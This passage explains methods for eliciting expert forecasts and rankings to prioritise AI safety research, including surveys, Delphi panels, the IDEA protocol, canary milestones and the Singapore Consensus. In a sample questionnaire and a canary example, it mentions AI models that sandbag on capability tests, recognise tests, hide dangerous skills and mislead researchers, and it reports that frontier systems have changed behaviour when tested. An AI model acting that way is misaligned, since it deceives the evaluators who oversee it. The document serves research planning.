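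Forecasts can change depending on whether a question asks for years or probabilities, even though both kinds of answer describe the same curve. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents were randomly assigned one of the two forms. For machines doing all tasks, Grace and colleagues found that the combined answers reached a 50% chance in 17 years when people gave years and in 34 when they gave probabilities. Asking for years also produced earlier forecasts in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

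Adamczewski's raw figures also show this. People who gave years expected a 50% chance in a median of 20 years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at a median of 30%. For automating a retail salesperson's work, people who gave probabilities put the chance by 2043 at a median of 50%, yet about 85% of those who gave years expected a 50% chance by then or sooner.

Organisers should therefore use the same answer format for lead time and preparation time. Otherwise the difference in format could by itself create years of apparent slack. If a shared format doubles both estimates, slack also doubles but keeps the same sign, and the chance of being late in the lognormal model doesn't change, because ln 2*P* − ln 2*L* = ln *P* − ln *L*. Nobody has shown that the format biases both quantities equally, so using the same one doesn't guarantee that the biases will cancel.

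Wording doesn't always have such large effects. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that four versions of a question about human extinction or something similarly bad produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. But Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on the form of the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events.

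For a small panel, quantiles are probably more convenient, because the organisers don't have to guess which years matter. The form should include a box for "never". In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate of the wait until a 90% chance of machines doing all tasks was about 457,000 years and the median was 50, evidently because a few people typed enormous numbers. Afterwards, the organisers can convert each expert's quantiles into a probability by a particular year and ask whether she still agrees.

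### What AI researchers said about alignment

AI Impacts has also asked questions that come close to measuring preparation need. Respondents first read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then judge how important the problem is and, compared with other problems in AI, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on today.

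In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important, and another 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. Of the respondents, 36% considered it harder than other problems and 21% considered it much harder. But respondents generally didn't think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. The 2022 answers were similar, and respondents in both years rated the problem as more important, harder and more valuable to work on now than respondents had in 2016.

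The last answer, that work on the problem today is only as valuable as work on other problems, is surprising because an early start seems sensible when a problem is important and unusually hard. A researcher might give this answer because they think advanced AI is 40 years away, or because they think it is near but expect little progress until better systems are available to study. Another might think that enough people are already working on the problem.

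A planner also can't convert "much harder" into years, because a hard problem might need one brilliant idea or 20 years of engineering. These questions would be more useful if they covered how long the work would take and how much starting five years later would reduce the chance of finishing on time.

In 2023, 70% of the same respondents wanted society to give safety research as a whole higher priority, and Portfolio reports 72% for the latest edition. These results are consistent with the answers to the other question, because that question compares one problem with the rest of AI, while this one compares safety research with its current priority. Neither figure helps anyone choose between safety problems.

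A question about explanations comes closer to giving a date. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. About 61% of respondents put the chance below 40%. This gives a planner some idea of when one part of interpretability might be in use, but the question didn't specify how much effort researchers would make or how anyone would check that a reason was true.

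### A questionnaire for one safety problem

The following form covers the detection of sandbagging. The thresholds are invented, and organisers should adjust them with a few specialists before sending out the form. It starts with three definitions:

- The problem is solved when testers can detect at least 90% of the models that researchers have secretly trained to sandbag, wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest models, and the five largest developers run the test before every release.
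- The need event is the first report by an independent institute that a commercial model could help an untrained person cause mass deaths, and that models of the same generation can hide such an ability from ordinary tests.
- The clear sign is the first independent demonstration that a commercial model sandbagged on a dangerous-capability test, although nobody had trained or told it to.

Experts then answer six questions:

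1. Need date. List the main things that have to happen before the need event. Assuming that nobody solves the problem, how many years from today until the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%? You may answer "never".
2. First clear sign. How many months before the need event do you expect the clear sign? Give a low, middle and high estimate, with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the true figure is lower. Enter zero if you expect no sign beforehand, or give the date if the sign has already appeared.
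3. Preparation time. List the steps from the start of serious work to a solution in use, including adoption. With 20 full-time researchers and today's AI tools, how many years until the chance of finishing reaches 10%, 50% and 90%?
4. What shortens it. What would your middle estimate in question 3 become with 100 researchers? What if AI agents could run most of the experiments, or if developers agreed in advance to adopt the test? Which step would still take longest?
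5. Connection between the dates. What would your middle estimate in question 3 become if the need event came at your 10% date in question 1, and if it came at your 90% date?
6. Confidence. If serious work starts today, what is the chance that the solution is in use before the need event? What if work starts only at the clear sign? What evidence would change your answers most?

Some experimental evidence supports asking experts to list steps in question 3. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, found that people who first broke a task into parts predicted longer completion times and underestimated the actual time less. Question 1 includes a similar list so that experts think about both dates in comparable detail.

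Question 2 asks for the warning time directly, because subtracting one median date from another doesn't generally give the median time between the two events. The need event in this form depends on a published report, which may appear after the danger has begun, so the organisers should choose a safety margin, perhaps six months, and subtract it from everyone's lead and warning times.

Question 6 lets the organisers check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Suppose she gives 2, 5 and 12.5 years for the need event and 2, 4 and 8 years for preparation, then puts the chance of finishing on time at 90%. If both durations are lognormal and independent, her estimates imply a chance of only about 60%. Even a correlation of 0.9 between their logarithms would raise it only to about 75%. The organisers should show her the calculation and ask which answer she wants to change.

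## One-round rating surveys

A one-round survey is a quick way to score a long list. Experts answer alone, so nobody can defer to a senior colleague's answer. O'Brien and colleagues ran one for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and describe the result as the first ranking of technical safety research to cover the field area by area.

### From 105 areas to one score

The researchers started from a published review of problems in language model safety and grouped their 105 research areas into 20 categories. About 15 specialists suggested changes before the survey launched. The researchers invited 515 people, including the first authors of papers that were good examples of work in each area and other specialists. About one in ten (53 people) responded between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Of the 43 who described their background, roughly half worked at universities and 84%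 specialised in machine learning or computer science.

Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. A category contained three to seven areas and took about ten minutes. For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know":

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
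- Tractability: about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on the area's challenges.

This produced 546 assessments, or about ten per person but only 5.2 per area. The researchers then multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a score they call "promise", which can be at most 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

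| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring language model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
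| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The ranking covers only 76 of the 105 areas, because the researchers dropped any that had fewer than three ratings on either question. That removed every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for keeping AI from concentrating power. Hardly anyone rated these areas, so their absence doesn't imply a low ranking.

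An agreement scale mostly records how sure people are, not how large they think an effect would be. Suppose one expert is certain that research in one area would cut the risk of severe harm by a tenth, and another thinks research in a different area has an even chance of cutting it by half. The first may well answer 5 and the second 3, although the second area has the larger expected effect. The two statements also leave out side effects. One respondent worried that research on emerging abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build dangerous abilities.

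### Why slow work sinks in the ranking

The importance statement contains no date, so an area the world needs solved next year can get the same score as one it needs solved in 2045. Only the tractability statement includes a time limit, which is two years and lowers the scores of slow work.

To make up for this, O'Brien and colleagues published a separate list of nine areas that respondents considered important but less tractable:

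| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves to outside machines | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
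| Confidential computing, which runs models inside protected hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting altered models and poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Access control ranks 44th by promise, although only two areas in the survey scored higher for importance. Weight security ranks 31st and tests of hacking ability rank fifth, although both scored 4.50 for importance. The whole gap comes from weight security scoring one point lower for tractability. If respondents had rated access control as tractable as the hacking tests, it would have tied for third place.

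For these areas, the researchers suggest coordinated programmes that last two to five years and cost more than $10 million, especially in cybersecurity and infrastructure. Their table of recommendations lists these programmes under "2-5 yrs", below a row for work that takes up to two years. If two problems have the same need date, the one with the longer preparation time has to start first, because a five-year programme that starts in 2028 delivers in 2033. A funder could easily read the table as recommending the reverse order, with the short projects first and the long programmes afterwards.

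The two-year limit penalises slow projects more if they begin with a long stretch of design, negotiation or basic theory that leaves little to measure. Respondents judged whether there would be measurable progress, and a ten-year project without such a start can make plenty in its first two years.

Low tractability also doesn't always mean a long preparation time. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls are designed so that developers can introduce them in steps within six to 12 months. At least part of weight security can therefore be put in place quickly. Protection against a foreign intelligence service may take much longer, and one score for the whole area can't separate the two.

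O'Brien and colleagues note that theoretical work clustered at the bottom of the ranking. The two-year limit doesn't explain this either. "Double descent", a puzzle about why very large networks generalise well, scored 3.33 for tractability, higher than access control, but ranked 74th out of 76 because its mean importance was 2.00. The three people who rated it didn't think solving it would prevent much harm.

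Organisers could reduce the time problem by asking about tractability twice, once for $10 million over two years and once for, say, $100 million over five. If an area scores low on the first question and high on the second, it needs more money, more time or both. A third version, with $100 million over two years, would help show which. Each extra question takes respondents a few seconds per area, and planners could use the answers to choose which areas need full estimates of preparation time.

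### How much one more answer could change

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it the maximum score of 5. If a fourth had answered 3, the mean importance would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 4 = 4.50 and the promise score 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13. The area would then have tied for fourth with tests of hacking ability.

The sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden abilities in models, has a much steadier score because 16 people rated it. One more importance rating of 3 would lower its score by only 0.34, compared with 2.13 for the top area. That would still drop it to eighth place, because the scores from sixth to tenth differ by less than 0.6. Small differences in rank mean very little, even for areas with many ratings.

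The amount of disagreement also matters. The standard error, a measure of how far an average would typically move if other experts from the same population had answered, is about 0.15 for the importance of detecting hidden abilities. It is about 0.47 for the importance of building AI with verifiable safety properties, although 12 people rated that area. The variance of 2.63 shows that some of them were enthusiastic and others dismissive, so the average of 3.92 does not mean that they all mildly agreed. For the top-ranked area, the standard error is zero because three people happened to give the same answer, which does not make the average certain.

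Four of the ten areas with the most disagreement concern hardware and infrastructure security. Some of this work probably has a long preparation time, so planners especially need to know why the experts disagreed. Some experts may have doubted that the hardware would help, and others that anyone could build it in two years. Published averages don't show these reasons, but a short comment box beside each rating might reveal them.

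The list of the 15 most promising areas also does not match its stated criterion. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it contains only areas that average at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15, safety in interactions between several AI agents (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50), score below 4 for tractability. In the full results, exactly 15 areas meet the criterion. The list omits two of them, transparency and communication protocols (ranked 16th) and alignment with several value systems at once (ranked 19th), so a funder who used it as a shortlist would have overlooked both.

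Other choices matter less. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 changes every product but leaves the top five in the same order and lowers access control only from 44th to 48th. The small number of ratings is a much bigger weakness than the way the scores are calculated.

### How many raters a stable ranking needs

Health researchers have studied this question with a much larger set of ratings. The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, sets research priorities by asking many scientists to propose and score ideas. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* recounts that reviewers repeatedly objected that another group of experts would have produced a substantially different ranking. Sachiyo Yoshida of the World Health Organization set out to test this objection.

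*Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens, 2016) reanalysed an exercise in which 91 people scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. Scorers judged each idea on five criteria, such as whether research could answer the question ethically and how much disease the result could prevent. None of the criteria was a length of time. A yes counted as 1, a no as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5, and scorers left a blank if they didn't know enough to judge.

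The researchers then drew random panels of between 15 and 90 people from the 91, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They drew 1,000 panels of each size and compared each panel's ranking with the full group's. By chance alone, two top-20 lists would share about two ideas. In the median case, the results were:

| Size of panel | Agreement with all 91 scorers |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 of the top 20 ideas |
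| 45 | Rank correlation of 0.95 across all 205 ideas |
| 55 | 15 of the top 20 ideas |
| 90 | 16 of the top 20 ideas |

Fifteen people can find many of the leading ideas, and adding people beyond about 50 makes the ranking only slightly more stable. Even with 90 people, about four of the top 20 ideas change, which is a good reason not to treat the boundary between 20th and 21st place as meaningful.

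The resampling has to draw smaller panels from a large one. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, instead resampled the first-round answers of 23 experts in healthcare quality to create artificial panels of 1,000 and 2,000. These panels closely resembled the original, and Akins and colleagues concluded that 23 people were enough. But the artificial panels contained only copies of the original 23 experts' answers, so they couldn't include any new views. Yoshida and colleagues consider this a major limitation. Their own design reduces the problem but can't remove it, since their panels all come from the same 91 people.

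The IAPS survey had 53 respondents, but they rated only the categories they chose, whereas most of the 91 health scorers could influence the score of every idea. Whether the IAPS survey had enough respondents therefore depends on the number of ratings per area. Only three of the 105 safety areas, all about evaluation, got at least 15 ratings on both questions, and none came close to 45.

Organisers would need around 460 respondents to collect 45 ratings for each of 105 areas if each person rated about ten. At the IAPS response rate, that means inviting about 4,500 people, which may be more specialists than the field has. A shorter list is more realistic. The same 546 assessments could have provided 45 ratings each for 12 areas. Organisers could first use a quick survey with few ratings per item to cut a long list to about a dozen, then ask everyone to rate all of those.

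The figure of 45 is only a rough guide for AI safety, because it comes from one exercise with yes-or-no questions. A later CHNRI paper, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, had 42 scorers and cites earlier experience and simulations suggesting that rankings converge with 40 or more. It also gives a 95% confidence interval for each idea's score. Such intervals would have been useful in the IAPS ranking, where readers have to compare the numbers of ratings themselves.

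Even a large panel's ranking can depend on where its members come from. When Yoshida and colleagues compared the 53 scorers in high-income countries with the 38 in low- and middle-income countries, the two top-20 lists shared only eight ideas. Scorers in the poorer countries were also more optimistic, with a median score of 72 out of 100 against 57. Some of the difference between the lists is expected, because two separate groups will usually differ more from each other than either differs from the whole. Still, the result suggests that a panel of 50 similar people can produce a stable ranking that may not represent the views of people unlike them.

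Yoshida and colleagues say they can't predict how a low response rate and self-selection would affect their results. In the IAPS survey, nine in ten people didn't take part, and those who did could choose to rate their own fields, which matters if specialists see their own work more favourably than outsiders do. Even a perfectly stable ranking can be wrong, and only later events can show whether it is.

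### A second ranking, for AI security

Gekker and colleagues drew up the first 60 projects in their agenda after interviewing five of the 30 specialists they had invited. A workshop with 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) brought the list to 68. Participants rated the importance of each project individually before discussing it, so these ratings resemble those from a one-round survey. The security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations published the agenda in July 2026.

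Afterwards, seven other experts rated the effort each project would take. Two researchers searched for existing work from roughly the past five years and counted the serious efforts already under way. They combined the three quantities as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that everyone working on a project contributes equally, so a new team joining three others gets credit for a quarter of the value. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers also converted the five-point scale from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording participants had seen.

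| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-resistant module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for top-level attack testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
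| Shared hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The conversion has a large effect on the ranking. With at most 14 raters, the published average and standard deviation for the deterrence strategy fit only one set of answers: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, which average 4.0 on the original scale. By the same reasoning, the permission frameworks received five 5s, five 4s and two 3s, an average of 4.25. So if the researchers had averaged the original ratings, the deterrence strategy, which came first, would have ranked below the permission frameworks, which came third. And if one of the four people who gave the deterrence strategy a 5 had given it a 4, it would have dropped from first to seventh.

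A steep scale may be justified, since some projects could matter far more than others. But it makes the result depend on a few top ratings, which is risky with so few raters. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme answers.

The cost-effectiveness list depends mainly on the part of the formula that combines effort and existing work. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives this combined figure, which is about 4 for the resource hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. The hub is only a fifth as important, but it is so much easier and has so much less existing work that it comes out over 100 times as cost-effective. For a planner with a deadline, existing work is a poor reason to pass over a problem, because several teams could already be working on confidential computing and still finish too late.

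Two projects appear on both published top-ten lists only because the researchers edited the lists. They merged three similar projects on sharing information, which had been on one list or the other, and then filled the gap in the importance list with the eleventh-ranked project, a risk management framework for agents. In the raw scores, only the auditing protocols are in both top tens, but the published cost-effectiveness list leaves them out. Irregular, which helped design the method, sells audits and attack testing. The researchers disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured anyone's business.

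Nevertheless, Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out, and the IAPS respondents reached a similar view of security engineering. Confidential computing is an example in both. This agreement is some evidence that these projects deserve a proper estimate of their preparation time, though the two exercises aren't fully independent. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of Irregular's agenda, gave feedback on the IAPS survey, and the IAPS list of research areas draws on work by Sella Nevo, one of the agenda's senior authors.

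## Delphi rounds and workshops

A one-round survey can show that experts disagree, but it gives them no chance to find out why. One of them may know something the others don't, or two may have read the question differently. In Delphi rounds or a workshop, experts learn each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

The Delphi method suits questions about time. According to *Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, organisers have usually asked Delphi panels for the dates or probabilities of specific future events.

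### How a Delphi works

A Delphi has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert keeps or revises her answer, and explains it if it is still far from the others.
4. The organisers repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach a stopping rule that they set beforehand.

In an invented example, five experts estimate how many years it will take to get a reliable test for sandbagging into use. They answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10, so the median is 3. The expert who answered 10 explains that all the large developers would have to agree to adopt the test, and that a similar agreement in another industry took 7 years. The others had considered only the time needed for research. In the second round the answers are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, and the median is 5.

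If the organisers had sent out only the median, the expert who said ten might have assumed she was wrong and moved to five. The panel would then have agreed more closely but lost its best piece of information. Anonymity also helps, because junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can back down without embarrassment.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, often two or three. Some organisers stop when enough answers fall close together. Others stop when the answers no longer change, which is probably the best rule for dates. If half the panel says two years, half says ten and nobody moves, another round may only wear people down. The organisers should then report both groups of answers rather than the median of six years, which nobody gave.

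### A Delphi with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel from 37 countries through four channels. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form on which anyone could nominate themselves, and approached people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 all belong to the panel of 272, about 40% of the panel came through the two untracked channels.

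Applicants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Only 12 people said they worked in government and nine at a frontier AI company.

The experts rated only the risks they said they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, covered 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. "Catastrophic" harm, the top level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

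They did this under both conditions, with no extra measures and with "pragmatic" ones. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the pragmatic measures short because a precise figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. The researchers acknowledge that experts may therefore have pictured different policies.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw histograms of the group's answers, along with the anonymous comments and a summary of them, and could revise their ratings. 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. The later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to reconsider it.

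These five risks had the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no extra measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
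| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Even with pragmatic measures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The intervals account for how the results might vary with a different panel, but not for a bias that the whole panel shares. The top five severity scores span only 0.05 points, so their order means almost nothing.

Average severity is also a poor guide to catastrophe. It counts a rise from level 2 to 3 the same as a rise from level 4 to 5, although the latter can add a million deaths. Suppose experts give one risk a 20% chance of level 5 and an 80% chance of level 2, and are sure that another will reach level 3. The first averages 2.6 and the second 3.0, so the risk that cannot become a catastrophe ranks higher. Something similar happened in the study, where AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) did not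 make the top five even though the panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the figure for false information.

The experts also judged who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible. For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and a large enough share fell exactly on it. Their methods section gives that share as more than 60%, but a supplementary file gives it as more than 50%. For example, if 55 of 100 experts answered 4, 38 answered 3 or 5, and seven answered below 3, the panel would have reached consensus under the 50% threshold but not the 60% one.

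The panel agreed most often on the highest vulnerability ratings. It reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". There was no consensus rule for severity because the experts gave whole distributions for it.

The written reasons were useful even where the ratings were unreliable. One item concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale did not cover harm to an AI. The comments showed that the experts had interpreted the item in different ways, so Saeri and colleagues left it out of the main figures. Without the comments, the low scores would have suggested that the experts thought the issue was unimportant. Each panellist also chose three top concerns from the full list, and these choices produced a different order from the specialists' ratings.

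The main gap for a research planner is that nobody asked which mitigations would work, how hard they would be or how long they would take. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi on how effective and tractable mitigations are. The same answer format could fill this gap and the one left by the single five-year window. Experts could divide 100 points among "before 2028", "2028 to 2030", "2031 to 2035" and "later or never", once for when the world needs a solution and once for when a team starting today would have it in use.

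### Working back from a goal

Panels that start with a list of risks still have to work out what to build. The UK Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024) started instead with four national goals: a sustainable environment, health and life sciences, national security, and a digital economy. The office recruited 60 experts, about 15 for each goal.

The experts first listed the technical capabilities that each goal would require, such as delivering effective health services in people's homes. Officials merged similar suggestions into lists of 10 to 20 and sent them back for checking. The experts then scored each capability anonymously from 1 (not directly relevant) to 5 (essential). Finally, each panel met to discuss and rescore the ten capabilities whose scores varied most. This produced a list of 68 capabilities, which the government used when it first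 compared its strategic interests in 50 technologies.

Focusing on disputed items saves time, but a panel can agree on something false. If all 15 experts underestimate the same job, their scores will barely vary and it won't be discussed at the workshop. The organisers could add two or three undisputed items to the agenda as a check.

The Government Office for Science asked about importance, but the same structure could produce start dates. For example, an invented plan might aim to secure model weights against foreign intelligence services by October 2032. The plan requires a hardware module that takes two years to design, then three to manufacture and one to install, so design has to start by October 2026. It also requires a staff vetting scheme, which takes one year and can wait until October 2031. If experts scored both as essential, a ranking by importance would not show that their start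 dates are five years apart.

### What a meeting adds and what it can spoil

People in a meeting can clear up a misunderstanding in two minutes that would take a month to resolve in a Delphi. Meetings also suit problems that no one person fully understands. A chip designer may know how long a module takes to design, while a data centre manager knows how long it takes to install, and together they can spot a step both left out.

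But people in a free discussion also hinder each other. Rowe and Wright (1996) call this "process loss". It can come from poor communication, dominant members or pressure to conform. Confidence is also a poor guide to who is right. Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that it may reflect a person's status more than their expertise.

Many research-planning meetings cannot guard against this because they never collect scores. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) is the programme of a two-day meeting in Washington that the US National Science Foundation requested to identify research priorities. The agenda lists talks, panels and open discussion, but no vote or rating. The final session allowed 50 minutes for the moderators' summaries and a conversation about priorities. Such a meeting can reveal neglected topics, but its list of priorities depends heavily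 on who speaks and who writes the notes.

An easy remedy is for participants to write down their estimates before anyone speaks, and again, privately, at the end. The organisers can then compare the two sets to see what the discussion changed. Gekker and colleagues collected only the first set at their AI security workshop.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, a procedure that ecologists and risk researchers have used widely, builds private scoring into a group discussion. The letters stand for its steps:

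1. Investigate. Experts study the question and each privately gives a first estimate.
2. Discuss. They see the group's answers, compare evidence and sort out what the words mean.
3. Estimate. Each privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts do not have to reach a consensus. Each gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate, a format that helps to reduce overconfidence, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023). In a longer version, they also state how sure they are that the truth lies between their limits, which makes it possible to compare cautious experts with bold ones.

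For instance, an expert's best estimate of a preparation time might be four years, and they might be 60% sure that it is between two and eight. To widen this to an 80% range, the organisers multiply each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80 ÷ 60. The lower limit becomes 4 − (2 × 1.33) = 1.3 years and the upper limit becomes 4 + (4 × 1.33) = 9.3 years. This correction is rough but better than averaging one person's 60% range with another's 95% range.

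IDEA has done well in tests where researchers could check the answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) describes 76 people, in eight groups, who estimated 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the second round improved on the first. In the 2023 work on replicability, five groups of five people predicted whether 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and they were right 84% of the time.

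These results are encouraging, though the protocol's developers produced some of the evidence themselves. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022), they cite the replication work in support of their method. Neither test involved anything like a safety problem with no past cases and a need date ten years away.

IDEA can also help sort a list by time. For the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, 38 participants submitted issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The researchers grouped the final 20 issues by whether they would matter most within five years, in five to ten years or later. Scores were anonymous in both rounds, and the organisers used the discussion to settle what terms meant, without seeking agreement on the answers.

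The method requires many estimates from each person. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes a project in which plant experts could each make up to 297 estimates, covering how 33 groups of species fared under nine kinds of land use. The organisers first held a one-hour briefing, and often revised the groups in response to the experts' objections. If a safety panel estimated lead, warning and preparation times for 12 problems, with four numbers for each time, each person would have to provide 144 numbers per round. The panel should probably begin with a briefing too, because a badly defined problem would waste 12 of each person's numbers.

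### Milestones that give early warning

So far, the experts have estimated warning time as if the warning sign had already been chosen. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to choose early signs of major AI progress, which it calls "canaries" after the birds that warned miners about bad air.

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone describe a method for choosing which milestones in AI progress to watch. Experts first name milestones, then work together on a causal graph, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that the first helps bring about the second. The milestones to watch are those that help bring about several others. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with harmful effects of language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

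A hypothetical graph for sandbagging might start with a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Arrows would lead from this ability to hiding a dangerous skill, behaving well only under observation, and misleading the researchers who study the model. Recognising tests is therefore the canary, or early warning sign. Waiting until a model hides a dangerous skill in a commercial product would leave much less time to prepare.

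Finding an earlier canary can make a team much less likely to finish late. In the earlier worked example, a team that waited for a sign with a median warning time of one year before starting a job with a median length of three years was late about 92% of the time. If the panel found a canary with a median warning time of two and a half years and the same spread, the team would be late about 59% of the time. That is still too often to justify waiting for the canary in this case. It would be more useful for a shorter job, or as the agreed point at which to expand a small team into a large one.

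A graph may also miss a route to the dangerous ability. If AI takes that route without passing the canary, the people watching the canary will get no warning and may feel safer than they should. Some warning signs have already appeared. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, treat abilities that undermine human control as early warnings of its loss, and report that over the past year some frontier systems have recognised tests and changed their behaviour as a result. Anyone who had chosen test recognition as the signal to start work should already have started.

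### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference whose organisers sought agreement on a text. For the first edition, an eight-member committee prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas. The committee sent the draft to all attendees of a meeting on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries. After several rounds of written and spoken comments, the organisers published the text as a record of broad agreement.

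Bengio and colleagues produced the second edition the same way. They updated the text around a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries on 18 and 19 May 2026, and published it in July. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

Participants commented on the wording in repeated rounds, as in a Delphi, and sometimes face to face. According to both editions' accounts of the process, they never scored anything. This produces agreement on what belongs in the document, which is much easier to reach than agreement on what should come first. A participant who cares about a missing topic can ask for another sentence without displacing anyone else's topic, whereas a ranking would require some participants to accept a low place for their own.

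The new edition goes further by naming the "most urgent" research directions in seven policy areas. But each area has four to six of them, about 35 in total, and nothing shows which areas should come first, so a funder with money for ten projects would still need a ranking.

The text contains useful but scattered remarks about time. Bengio and colleagues report a broad expectation that strong hacking abilities will spread and cause disruption within months, and say that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years". On AI-generated sexual abuse images, they consider the science fairly mature and see the main obstacles as standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A planner could infer from this that much of the remaining preparation time is for getting companies to act, and that another large research grant may not shorten it much.

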